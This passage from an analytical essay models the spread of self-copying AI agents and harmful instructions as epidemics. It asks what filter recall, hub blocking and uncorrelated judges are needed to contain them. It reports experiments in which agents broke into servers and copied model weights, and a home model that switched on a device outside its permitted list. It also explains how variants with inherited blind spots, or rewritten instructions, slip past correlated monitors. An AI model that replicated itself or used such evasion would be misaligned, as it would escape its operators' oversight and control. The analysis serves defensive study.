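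The operator could instead leave the hubs running and filter everything they send and receive. This requires a recall of 99.03%, barely above the 99.01% needed when the filter covers all traffic, even though a quarter of the links have no hub at either end and go unchecked. If a random quarter of the links went unchecked instead, m would be at least 25 even with a perfect filter. The formula R(1 − fr) therefore applies only when the gaps in coverage are unrelated to the network's structure.

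The chance of an outbreak also depends on where the seed lands. If the filter in this example has 98% recall, m is about two. A seed at an ordinary agent then has only a 1.6% chance of causing an outbreak, compared with 81% for a seed at a hub. In Newman's model, these percentages are also the shares of each group that an outbreak would reach, so it would affect 81% of the hubs but only 1.6% of the other agents. An operator who checked a random sample of agents could easily miss an outbreak that had reached most of the hubs.

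Newman calculated the effect of capping connections in a model of a sexually transmitted disease. The number of partners a person has, or their degree, follows a power law in this model, with the number of people who have k partners proportional to k⁻³. Capping the number of partners at around 100 changes the behaviour of 1.3% of people and raises the threshold from zero to 0.52. Newman also showed that a disease cannot spread on any power-law network if a carrier's chance of transmission along each link is inversely proportional to the carrier's degree. A hub with 400 contacts then passes on no more copies in total than an agent with four.

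Hubs also matter for behaviour that spreads by repeated persuasion. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents whose choices followed response patterns taken from four language models. After the agents had agreed on one of two words, the researchers permanently fixed some of them on the other. In the network where the number of connections per agent was most unequal, the median share of fixed agents needed to change the group's choice was 3% when they were placed at the hubs, 16% at random positions and 35% at the least connected positions. These shares are not infection thresholds, because the simulation models conventions, with each agent weighing its five latest interactions.

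### Networks with no threshold

In some networks, the threshold tends to zero as the network grows. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, studied networks whose degrees follow a power law with an exponent of 3, and expected qualitatively similar results for exponents between 2 and 3. The largest hubs in such a network grow with it, so ⟨k²⟩ increases without limit while ⟨k⟩ approaches a finite value. A filter with uniform recall below 100% therefore cannot guarantee that every chain dies out.

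In records of 814 computer viruses from 1996 to 2000, some types of virus had a characteristic lifetime of about 14 months, although antivirus software usually appeared within days or weeks. Yet the viruses that persisted never infected more than a tiny fraction of computers. Under a model with a normal threshold, nearly all of them would have needed spreading rates just above it, which is very unlikely. A power-law network could explain the pattern, because a virus can persist on it at any spreading rate but remains rare if the rate is low.

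Their model lets a cured computer catch the virus again. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review, notes that the threshold also vanishes in models without reinfection when the exponent is below 3. *Absence of epidemic threshold in scale-free networks with connectivity correlations* reports that, for exponents from 2 to 3, the threshold is still absent when nodes tend to link to others of similar or different degree.

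A better filter still helps on such a network. In Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's approximation for low spreading rates, the infected share is 2·exp(−1/(3λ)), where λ is the infection rate along a link divided by the cure rate. If a filter cuts λ from 0.1 to 0.05, the share falls from about 7% to 0.25%.

Real networks are finite, so their threshold is low but not zero. Passaro and colleagues built networks with an exponent of 2.5, a minimum degree of four and a maximum equal to the square root of the number of agents. Newman's formula gives such a network a threshold of about 5.6% with 10,000 agents and 1.7% with a million. If half of contacts transmit, this increase in size alone raises the required recall from 89% to 97%.

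### Hubs in a real network of agents

Moltbook, a social platform where AI agents post and comment, shows how unequal such a network can be. Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks*, collected data on 39,924 of its users. The median user received comments from six others, the mean was 14, and one user received comments from 1,031. Users who commented on many others mattered more to the network's connections than users who received comments from many others. Removing the 1% of users who had commented on the most others cut the giant cluster, the largest group of connected users, to 75% of its size, while removing the 1% with the most commenters left 98%. Removing a fifth of all users at random left 78% of the cluster, but removing the same number of the most active commenters left 15%.

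The 75% figure measures only whether a path exists, assuming every link always transmits, so it doesn't show that blocking the top 1% achieves little. In the example with 400-link hubs, about 85% of the remaining agents also stay connected after all the hubs are removed, yet the threshold becomes 135 times as high. Whether blocking Moltbook's most active commenters would have a comparable effect depends on T, which Sodano and colleagues did not measure.

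An operator often lacks a map of the network. To reach hubs without one, Cohen and colleagues proposed picking nodes at random and immunising one random contact of each. Nodes with many contacts are chosen more often, for the same reason that a copy following a random link tends to land on a hub. On power-law networks with exponents between 2 and 3, random immunisation has to cover almost every node, but this method needs to cover only about 25%.

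It works even better when hubs are as prominent as in the 400-link example. With half of the links transmitting, Cohen and colleagues' equations imply that the operator has to ask roughly 12% of the agents to name a contact. The named agents make up about 7% of the population and include 99.7% of the hubs, and blocking them brings m below one without any filter. Blocking agents at random would have to remove 99% of them to do the same. A compromised agent might name a false contact, so an operator who has message logs should use those to find contacts instead.

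### Forums that every agent reads

On a forum, each post can reach every agent, so all participants are hubs. Wang and Saxena, whose study is mainly about market crashes, modelled this as a branching process with R = fan-out × p, where p is the chance that an agent reading a harmful message both follows it and passes it on. They used published success rates of attacks on AI models for p, which are probably too high because an agent may follow a message without passing it on.

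The lowest of these rates among current leading models is 10.7%. At that rate, a message with ten readers gives R = 1.07 and a 14% chance of an outbreak from one seed. With 20 readers, the chance is 85%. Wang and Saxena point out that fan-out and p matter only through their product. If developers make agents ten times as resistant while the forum grows tenfold, R stays the same.

A filter needs higher recall on a larger forum. With 1,000 agents and p = 10.7%, R is about 107 and the filter needs just over 99% recall. With 10,000 agents, it needs 99.9%. If recall stays fixed while the forum grows, the forum will eventually cross the threshold, unless p falls at least as fast as the number of agents rises.

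A forum filter usually checks a post once, before anyone reads it, so leaks are less frequent but larger. With 1,000 agents and 99% recall, 99 in 100 harmful posts reach nobody, and the hundredth converts about 107 readers at once. The average m is the same as if the filter checked the post separately for each reader. But an operator can see many harmful posts blocked before the first one gets through, so a good early record is weak evidence that the filter will prevent spread.

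Wang and Saxena's conclusion that any forum with more than ten agents can have an outbreak is less alarming than it sounds. Their model assumes that each hop reaches new agents, but on a forum the second harmful post has the same readers as the first. An outbreak among eleven agents also can't grow large. For thousands of agents, the result depends on what the 10.7% success rate represents. If each reading independently has that chance of success, 20 harmful posts convert about 90% of the readers. If instead 10.7% of the agents are susceptible and the rest are resistant, the first post converts nearly all the susceptible ones and later posts add almost nothing. The success rate alone can't distinguish these cases, but testing the same agents with several harmful messages could.

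Agents may also read only a small part of a forum. The Moltbook user with the most commenters received comments from 1,031 users, about 2.6% of the total, although many more may have read the posts without commenting. Even if only those 1,031 had read a harmful post, a p of 10.7% would give 110 new copies. Limited attention therefore lowers the required recall only slightly for the most popular users, but a great deal for the median user, who had six commenters.

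### Where the random-network model fails

Newman's formula assumes the network is random apart from its degrees, which means that in a large network two contacts of the same agent are almost never in contact with each other. In real networks, an agent's contacts are often connected, so a copy wastes some attempts on agents that another copy has already reached. This clustering usually makes the formula overestimate the spread from simple contact, so the recall calculated from it is higher than necessary.

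Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, compared Moltbook with random networks that had the same degrees. They found that Moltbook was much more clustered and more strongly divided into communities. However, in a sample of 5,000 agents, closed triangles were rarer than in the random networks, so their evidence on clustering is mixed.

They also found that Moltbook's hubs tend to link to agents with few connections rather than to one another. This can raise the threshold considerably. Suppose the hubs in the earlier example each have 396 links, all to ordinary agents, and those agents link only to hubs. A copy at a hub has 395 onward links, but a copy at an ordinary agent has only three, so growth per step averages the square root of 395 × 3, or about 34. The threshold is then 2.9% instead of 0.5%, and the required recall falls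 from 99% to 94%. An operator who knows only how many links each agent has can't tell these two networks apart.

The formula can be too optimistic when agents change contacts. An agent with four contacts might make 100 attempts to pass on a copy, with a filter that misses 5% of them. If its contacts are fixed and it received its copy from one of them, it can convert at most three others, and converts 2.2 on average. If it meets a new agent at every attempt, it converts five on average. In Passaro and colleagues' simulations, constantly reshuffling the links shortened the median time to agreement by 14%, and by 45% in the ten slowest cases, because fixed neighbours had prolonged local disagreements. AI agents that find new partners for each task may be closer to the reshuffled case, and for them the number of attempts matters more than the number of contacts at any one time.

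The model has another error, even on a truly random network. Newman treated transmission along each link as independent, but an agent that runs for longer has more time to transmit along all of its links. *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks* shows that the model still gives the correct threshold, average outbreak size below the threshold and final epidemic size, but gives the wrong chance that a seed starts an epidemic. The 1.6% and 81% in the hub example therefore hold only if all agents remain active for about the same time.

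## Misses that are passed on from copy to copy

A filter that misses a file because of its wording will probably miss an identical repost too, so the misses are not independent. These *inherited misses* make average recall misleading, because the copies that get through and multiply are the ones the filter is worst at catching.

Suppose 1,000 harmful agents each try to start five more. The filter stops 99% of the attempts by 990 of them. The other ten have a feature that hides them from the filter and that their successors inherit, so it stops none of their attempts. In the first round, the filter stops 98% of the 5,000 attempts. If its misses were independent, m would be 0.1 and the agents would soon die out. Instead, the next generation has about 50 visible agents and 50 invisible ones, and the filter stops only 49% of their attempts. The generation after that has two or three visible agents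 and 250 invisible ones, and the filter stops only 1%. From then on the population grows fivefold per generation, although the filter has not changed and would still stop 98% of attempts by the original mix of agents.

A variant can keep spreading even if the filter catches most copies of it. With R = 20, a filter with 99% recall should give m = 0.2. But if recall is 99.9% on nine-tenths of the variants and 91% on the rest, the harder variants have m = 1.8 and keep spreading. The filter therefore needs recall above 1 − 1/R on each variant separately. If variants also differ in R, whether spread continues depends on the variant with the highest product of R and leak rate.

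### A branching process with two types

A *two-type branching process* counts visible and invisible copies separately. Let r be the recall on visible copies, and let u be the chance that a visible copy's successor becomes invisible before the filter checks it. Each copy of either type makes R attempts on average, and the filter never catches an invisible copy. The average numbers of new copies that get through form the *mean offspring matrix*:

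| | New visible copies | New invisible copies |
|---|---|---|
| From one visible copy | R(1 − u)(1 − r) | Ru |
| From one invisible copy | 0 | R |

An eigenvalue of this matrix is a number λ for which some mix of the two types keeps its proportions from one generation to the next while its size changes by the factor λ. The eigenvalues solve

(R(1 − u)(1 − r) − λ)(R − λ) = 0

so they are the two entries on the diagonal. With R = 5, r = 99% and u = 1 in 10,000, they are 0.05 and 5. The largest eigenvalue is the growth factor once the chain contains an invisible copy. It equals R however good the filter is at catching visible copies, and however small u is. A small u only makes it less likely that an invisible copy appears.

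The zero in the matrix means that invisible copies never have visible successors. If only a share h of their successors are also invisible, and the filter stops nearly all the others, the invisible type grows by a factor of about Rh. It can sustain itself only if h is above 1/R, or one in five when R is 5. If a copy's visibility doesn't depend on its parent's, the two rows of the matrix are identical and the largest eigenvalue is R times the average leak rate, as in the simple formula. The value of h is close to one when a file is copied exactly, but may be much lower when each agent rewrites an instruction in its own words.

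### How a contained chain escapes

Even if every seed is visible, an invisible copy can arise later. In the example with R = 5, a visible seed leads on average to 1/(1 − 0.05), or about 1.05, visible copies, including itself. Each of them makes five attempts, and each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing an invisible copy. With Poisson numbers of successors, an invisible copy has a chance s = 99.3% of starting an outbreak. The chance that a seed leads to an escape is therefore about

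Rus / (1 − R(1 − r)) = 5.2 in 10,000

With 10,000 first outputs, the chance of at least one outbreak is 99.5%. If the filter also checked those first outputs, it would let through about 100 of 10,000 visible ones. But if one first output in 10,000 is already invisible to the filter, the chance of an outbreak is still about 65%.

Antia, Regoes and colleagues (2003), in *The role of evolution in the emergence of infectious diseases*, used this kind of model for animal diseases that infect people but at first spread too poorly among them to cause an epidemic. They found that the chance of an epidemic is roughly proportional to the mutation rate. That chance also depends strongly on the original pathogen's reproduction number but only modestly on the mutant's. Their mutation rate is measured over successful infections only. In the example, a rate of 1 in 10,000 defined that way would give an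 escape chance of about 5 in a million, because the filter stops 99% of visible copies and the rate excludes those. The higher figure applies when copies change before the check, for instance because an agent rewrites its instructions for each successor. Every attempt is then a chance to escape, including the many that the filter would have blocked if the copy had not changed.

The next table shows how the escape chance depends on recall for visible copies, with R and u as before.

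| Recall on visible copies | m for visible copies | Escapes per 10,000 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.95 | 91 |
| 85% | 0.75 | 20 |
| 95% | 0.25 | 6.6 |
| 99% | 0.05 | 5.2 |
| 99.9% | 0.005 | 5.0 |
| 100% | 0 | 5.0 |

Once recall on visible copies is above about 95%, improving it further hardly helps, because most escapes come directly from the seeds' own attempts. Near the threshold, better recall matters a great deal, because long chains of visible copies give many more chances for change. Antia and colleagues had the same concern about monkeypox. Smallpox vaccination gives about 85% protection against monkeypox, so ending vaccination raises the virus's reproduction number. Even if that number stays below one, the longer chains of infection give the virus more opportunities to adapt to people.

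An escape can be hard to notice at first. If 10,000 visible copies are active when the filter starts, the next six generations average 505, 50, 128, 631, 3,157 and about 15,800 copies. The filter seems to have nearly eliminated the problem by the second generation, but by the sixth there are more copies than at the start. The log of blocked attempts is even more misleading, because invisible copies never appear in it. Blocks fall from about 49,500 to 2,500, then 120, then six.

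A simulation in *Epidemic spreading under mutually independent intra- and inter-host pathogen evolution* shows the same pattern. A strain with a reproduction number of 0.25 almost died out, then returned after mutations made it more than four times as transmissible. In *Dynamics of Cancer Recurrence*, Foo and Leder (2013) studied this pattern in tumours that shrink under treatment and later regrow from resistant cells. The timing of the regrowth depends on the tumour's initial size, the mutation rate and how fast each type of cell grows or declines.

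Past extinctions also do not make the next seed safer. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* models each new introduction as starting again with the original, poorly adapted pathogen. In the filter example, the chance that 1,000 seeds in a row produce no escape is 59%.

The invisible type may also exist before anyone installs the filter. Iwasa, Michor and Nowak (2003) considered this case in *Evolutionary dynamics of escape from biomedical intervention*, where treatment begins in an already diverse population. With R = 5 and no filter, one copy produces an average of 15,625 copies in the sixth generation. If invisible copies spread as well as visible ones, about nine of these are already invisible. In *A Deadly Selection*, Greener describes Iwasa and colleagues' critical population size, beyond which escape becomes possible. The comparable figure in the filter example is about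 1,900 visible copies, at which one escape is expected even if none of them has changed yet.

### Changes that damage the copy

These figures assume that an invisible copy spreads as well as a visible one. But most random changes to a working program or a precise instruction make it worse, and text that passes through several models tends to lose detail. *Building pyramids against the evolutionary emergence of pathogens*, which models viruses that attack bacteria, includes a similar effect. Each escape mutation reduces the rate of reproduction by a fraction c, so one mutation multiplies the rate by 1 − c and two multiply it by (1 − c)².

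The protection this gives depends on R. At R = 5, a change that hides a copy would have to reduce its successors by more than 80% to keep the invisible type below the threshold. At R = 1.2, a 17% reduction is enough. Damage therefore gives the most protection against outputs that barely spread, which are also the easiest for a filter to contain.

Alexander and Day (2010), in *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens*, found that a higher mutation rate usually makes emergence more likely, but not always when mutations can harm the pathogen. Similarly, an agent that heavily rewrites its instructions for every successor might produce versions the filter misses more often and still spread less, because many of the rewritten versions no longer work. The 1 in 10,000 in the example should therefore count only changes that both hide the copy and leave it able to spread. But an AI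 agent might also choose its changes and test whether a new version works before using it, in which case the models of random mutation would underestimate how often it escapes.

The number of changes a copy needs matters more than how much each change slows its spread. Antia and colleagues found that the chance of emergence is roughly proportional to the mutation rate raised to the power of the number of changes required. Their estimate is higher if the intermediate forms already spread better than the original, and lower if they spread worse. The main argument for using two filters that look for different things is that a copy would need more changes to get past both.

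### Two filters with the same blind spot

Two filters with 99% recall together let through 1 in 10,000 dangerous items if their misses are independent. If they miss the same items, they let through 1 in 100, and the second filter adds nothing. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an example with ten AI safety methods that each fail 10% of the time. The probability that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion if their failures are independent, and 1 in 10 if they are perfectly correlated.

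Between these extremes, let ε be the miss rate of each filter and φ the correlation between their misses, which is zero when the misses are independent and one when they always coincide. Both filters miss an item with probability

ε² + φε(1 − ε)

| Correlation φ | Share that both 99% filters miss | R at which m reaches one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 920 |
| 0.4 | 0.41% | 250 |
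| 1 | 1% | 100 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the joint leak rate about 11 times what it would be if the filters were independent. The last column assumes that each new copy gets a fresh chance of being caught. If misses are instead passed on from copy to copy, an item that gets past both filters spreads as though there were no filters. At φ = 0.4, about one dangerous item in 250 would get past both, and an outbreak could start at any R above one.

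How often a visible copy escapes also depends on whether the filters share blind spots. Suppose a copy needs a separate change to hide from each filter, and each change has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring. The other filter still stops a copy with only one of the changes 99% of the time. With R = 5, the escape chance per seed is then about 5.5 in 100 million, mostly from copies that make both changes at once. If a single change hides a copy from both filters, the chance is again about 5 in 10,000, roughly 10,000 times as high.

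### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether filters that check an agent's actions before they run miss the same actions, using 560 that a filter should block. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of these actions. Together they missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A set of 174 fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% on its own, but the rules and one of these judges together missed only 1.3%, about what would be expected if their errors were independent. When Yang counted a referral to a human as a miss, the median correlation between misses was 0.43 for two AI judges and 0.01 for the rules and a judge.

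Using judges from different companies made little difference. Yang expresses each combination as the number of independent filters that would perform equally well. A judge from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek together performed like 1.26 independent filters, while the rules and one judge performed like about two. The rules and all four main judges together missed two of the 560 actions. Two misses are too few to give a precise rate, but if the filters' errors had been independent, they would have missed only about one action in 280,000.

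Part of this correlation arises because some actions are hard for any judge to assess. Yang estimates this part at 32% to 62%, depending on the method. The cause matters less to a filter operator than the result, since a copy that is hard for every judge to assess gets past them all, and its successors may too.

Similar correlations appear in other tasks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. For k judges with mean correlation φ, the number of effective independent votes is

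k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

which gives 2.2 for the nine judges. However many judges an operator adds, the number cannot exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models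 become more capable. The models in both studies are now old, but the pattern may persist. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. None of these results comes from filters with 99% recall, whose few remaining misses could coincide more or less often than those of weaker filters.

The legal test also shows why a filter should not rely on a majority vote. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. Even if only one filter in a group recognizes a dangerous item, the group can still catch it by blocking any item that at least one filter flags. This rule also produces more false positives. Nine filters that each wrongly flag 2% of harmless items would together flag almost 17% if those errors were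 independent. Correlation lowers that figure, but it also lowers the number of extra dangerous items the group catches.

### Making misses less likely to recur

Yang's results favour combining different kinds of filter, such as fixed rules and an AI judge, over adding more AI judges. But fixed rules work well only on what their developers anticipated. The rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions in the two collections that their developers had used to tune or patch them, and 52.9% in a third collection, which covered cloud services and other areas the rules did not target. On a set of risky code snippets from another team, every filter missed most of the cases, and the correlation between the rules and the judges was about midway between independence and complete overlap. Yang also did not test attackers who adapt to the filters, and someone who knows the rules could write an action that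 matches none of them.

Filters with different designs can also make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated judge on tasks such as grading essays. The researchers tested three language models on 84 cases that this judge had gotten wrong with high confidence. The models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, when about 121 would have been expected. This may be because all the judges followed the same written criteria, and the correct label differed from the one those criteria seemed to support. Two filters that apply the same written policy could miss the same harmful outputs for the same reason.

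The filter should also differ from the model it checks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that if one family of models writes, defends and tests software, a flaw that the family tends to overlook can pass through all three stages. Outside evidence may help more than another opinion. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes a fact-checking system that takes the riskier approvals from a panel of judges and checks them against evidence, since the judges may agree only because they share an error. For a self-copying agent, such evidence might be a record of the new processes it started. This helps only if the evidence exists and the agent cannot alter it.

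Operators can also retrain a filter on what leaked, which makes an invisible variant visible. Retraining quickly matters because any copy still active when the new filter starts could produce another invisible variant. At R = 5, an invisible copy leads on average to 125 copies in the third generation and 3,125 in the fifth. If the retrained filter catches 99% of them and a new hiding change is as easy to make as the last, the chance of another escape is about 6% with 125 active copies and 80% with 3,125. Both figures are higher if some copies have already made the new change. Retraining also requires someone to find the leaked copies, which the filter did not flag.

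The leaked items used for training must be ones that got past the whole set of filters. In Yang's study, an extra set of rules for cloud services reduced the rules' own miss rate by 20%, but it caught nothing that had got past any group of three judges. All four judges already blocked every additional dangerous action it caught in the cloud services collection. Training each filter on its own misses can therefore improve every filter's score without reducing what gets through the whole set.

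Rules that ignore content, such as a cap on how many agents one agent may start, affect visible and invisible copies equally. In the matrix, better recall changes only the row for visible copies, while a rule that blocks a fixed share of all attempts shrinks every entry, including the R that drives an escape. At R = 5, the rule would have to block more than 80% of attempts to contain an invisible type by itself. It would also block harmless agents that start others as often, and it wouldn't affect copies on machines the operator doesn't control.

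A weaker rule can still give retraining time to work. If it lowers R from 5 to 2, an invisible copy leads to 32 copies in the fifth generation instead of 3,125. The chance that one of them escapes the retrained filter is about 0.5% instead of 80%.

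## How far AI agents have been seen to spread and to influence one another

Nobody knows R for AI agents on real networks, but experiments have measured parts of it. For a self-copying program, R is the product of three numbers: how many machines a copy tries to reach before it stops, the share of those machines that are vulnerable to it, and its success rate on the vulnerable ones. If a copy tries 200 machines, 5% of them are vulnerable, and it succeeds on 30% of the vulnerable ones, R is 3. In most tests, researchers fix the first two numbers and measure only the third.

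Estimating R requires records of which copy produced which, from the early period when targets were still plentiful. The final size of an outbreak is not enough, because the N copies in a finished outbreak, including the original, together produced N − 1 new ones. That average is just under one per copy, however fast the copies spread.

### Copying a whole model to another server

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether an agent could break into a server, transfer a language model to it and start a working copy there. They gave each agent a single target with one planted weakness, and counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests. The table shows the results for the first transfer.

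| Model | Successes, leaving out refusals | Successes in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
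| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | 0 of 132 | 0 of 177 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0 of 25 | 0 of 26 |

The last column is the better guide to R for an unmodified model, because a copy that refuses makes no further copies. The middle column gives the rates without refusals, which Air and colleagues emphasise, and is closer for an open-weight model that somebody has trained not to refuse.

The Qwen models, which are open-weight, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B instead. The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 applies only to the first copy, because the weaker Qwen model has to make the next one.

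Breaking into a target was often easier than leaving a working copy on it. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs but left a working copy in only two. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, took control in 35 of 36 runs and left a copy in 29. The smaller Qwen model also improved from 0% to 13% between versions 3.5 and 3.6. Rates from May 2026 may therefore be too low for current models.

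At a success rate of 27%, a copy of Qwen3.6-27B would have to try four equally easy targets for R to exceed one. At 7%, a copy of Qwen3.5-122B would have to try about 14. The experiment does not show how many such targets a copy could find.

The researchers also tested later handovers by saving successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B and starting new runs from them. Excluding runs where the model refused, 9% succeeded at the second handover and 6% at the third. The targets also differed between handovers, so the decline from 19% at the first doesn't show that the copies got worse. With one attempt at each handover, the chance of completing all three would be about one in a thousand. Refusals would lower it further, since the model refused in 327 of the 421 runs at the third handover.

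Qwen3.6-27B completed a chain of three handovers across servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, with no human help after the first prompt. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, an average of 54 minutes per generation. This shows that a copy can produce another copy. The test couldn't show growth in the number of copies, because each copy had only one target and so could have at most one successor.

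Air and colleagues put the usual time for one replication at 30 to 60 minutes. If R were 2 and each generation took an hour, the tenth generation would have about a thousand copies after ten hours. They compare this speed with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intrusion, according to the security firm Mandiant. This speed matters only if R is above one, and their experiment does not show whether it is.

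### A worm that could choose its targets

Guan and colleagues' worm could choose among the 33 machines of its test network, so their study comes closer to measuring R. In 15 seven-day runs, the worm took administrator control of 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4. The chains of copies lasted 5.1 generations on average and seven at most. The worm gained administrator control in about 44% of attempts and copied itself in 88% of those, or roughly 39% of all attempts. It reached more than 39% of the network because other copies often retried a machine after one had failed.

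R was clearly above one at the start of these runs. Growth by a constant factor of about 1.5 per generation would give 20 machines over five generations. Early copies probably had more than 1.5 successors each and late ones fewer, because the number of untouched machines fell during each run. Averaged over a whole run, each copy had 0.95 successors, just under one as in any finished outbreak.

The number of infected machines grew linearly at first, whereas a branching process above the threshold grows exponentially. So the copies were probably limiting one another almost from the beginning. They reserved targets to avoid duplicating work, and with only 33 machines there were soon few left to reserve. The copies also shared the passwords they found, which could give larger groups the advantage that Crawley and Tanaka described. If it did, the effect was too weak to accelerate growth in a network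 this small.

Most of the copies could not have operated alone, because only five of the 33 machines were designated as having the graphics processors needed to run the worm's language model. Copies elsewhere sent their queries to machines that could run it, so a defender who shut down all of those machines would leave the other copies unable to plan attacks. In the main experiment, the researchers served all these queries from a shared pool, so they tested separately whether the worm could install the model on new hardware. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts.

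Every machine in the test network had at least one weakness, and none had active defences. Suppose that one machine in 50 on a real network is vulnerable, and that the worm succeeds against those as often as it did in the test. A copy that makes one attempt per machine would then need to try about 130 machines to produce one new copy on average. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the experiment as better evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can operate unnoticed, because the researchers deliberately left out features for hiding.

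Adaptation can still raise R by making more machines vulnerable. A conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks and stops when people patch those flaws. The AI worm read public security notices during the runs. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on three machines with flaws disclosed after its model's training ended. Guan and colleagues cite NotPetya, a worm without this ability, which caused more than $10 billion in damage in 2017 even though a patch for the flaw it used had been available for months.

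### Small models on household devices

Servers with powerful graphics processors are scarce, but there are many cheap devices with poor security. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the example of Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, mostly TV boxes and routers. Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, tested how well AI models could use such hardware.

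They first ran a model with 26 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. No single box had enough memory, so each held part of the model. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens, or word fragments, per second, so a thousand tokens would take about 43 minutes. If each running copy of an agent needs 15 boxes, it has to take over more than 15 others for R to exceed one.

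In a separate test, Zhou and Freeman placed a worm in a simulated network of eight Android devices. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five trials. In the fifth it reached seven, according to 华尔街见闻. But GLM-5.2 installed a different model on the devices, one with eight billion parameters. The small models that Zhou and Freeman tested could do many of the individual steps but not the whole sequence, so the installed model probably could not have continued the spread by itself. They expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026.

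One result suggests that R can rise as a chain grows. When small models left notes for later copies, their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. If nothing else changed, this would raise an R of 0.9 to almost 1.7. A chain that began with R below 1 could therefore rise above it, if the chain survived long enough for later copies to benefit from the notes. An operator who measured only the first generation would miss this increase.

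Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to double within days, but converting that growth rate into a reproduction number, m, requires knowing how long each copy lasts. Suppose the number of copies doubles every three days when nobody removes any. Each copy then produces a new one every 4.3 days on average. If owners or defenders remove copies after 30 days on average, m is about 7. If they remove them after two days on average, m is below 0.5 and the chain dies out.

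### Easy targets, large files and visible traffic

Critics of these experiments mostly accept the results but doubt that they carry over to real networks. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that in the Anthropic test Nolan wrote about, the researchers' own software launched the agents, the instructions told them to spread, and the target machines required no password. Zhou and Freeman give the last of these as their reason for calling their results an upper bound. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, also quotes their admission that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

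The Palisade targets were easy too. Each stored its login details where the agent could reach them after a single break-in, which Air and colleagues say is rare in real web applications. The researchers also told the agent which machine to attack. Outside the test, a copy would have to find servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable graphics processors. Air and colleagues think this search would probably be the main obstacle, so their measured success rates leave out the factor most likely to keep R low.

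Large model files are slow and conspicuous to copy. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes, and sending that much in half an hour requires a connection of more than 500 megabits per second. A defender could look for such transfers. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine at organisations that run AI models, and that these organisations are also the ones with suitable hardware. They add that agents used several transfer methods and set up each copy differently, so a single fixed rule might miss many of them.

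Smaller models are easier to move but less capable. Saxton ran a one-billion-parameter model, stored in a 768-megabyte file, on a cheap computer that controls the lights at home. It followed the rules it was given, then switched on a garage light not on its list of permitted devices. One household trial is weak evidence, but Zhou and Freeman's small models also struggled to complete a series of steps without a mistake. They estimate, by extrapolating from past progress, that this gap will close within months.

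O'Reilly, a cybersecurity expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, said that malware has copied itself for decades but knew of no case outside a laboratory in which it had done so with its own language model. Experts who spoke to Live Science were more worried about criminals using agents to automate known attacks than about agents spreading spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which saw no spontaneous attempts at replication even as success on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. This is good evidence that seeds from spontaneous replication were rare in those models, but it is little evidence about R after somebody deliberately releases a worm.

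### Instructions that pass from agent to agent

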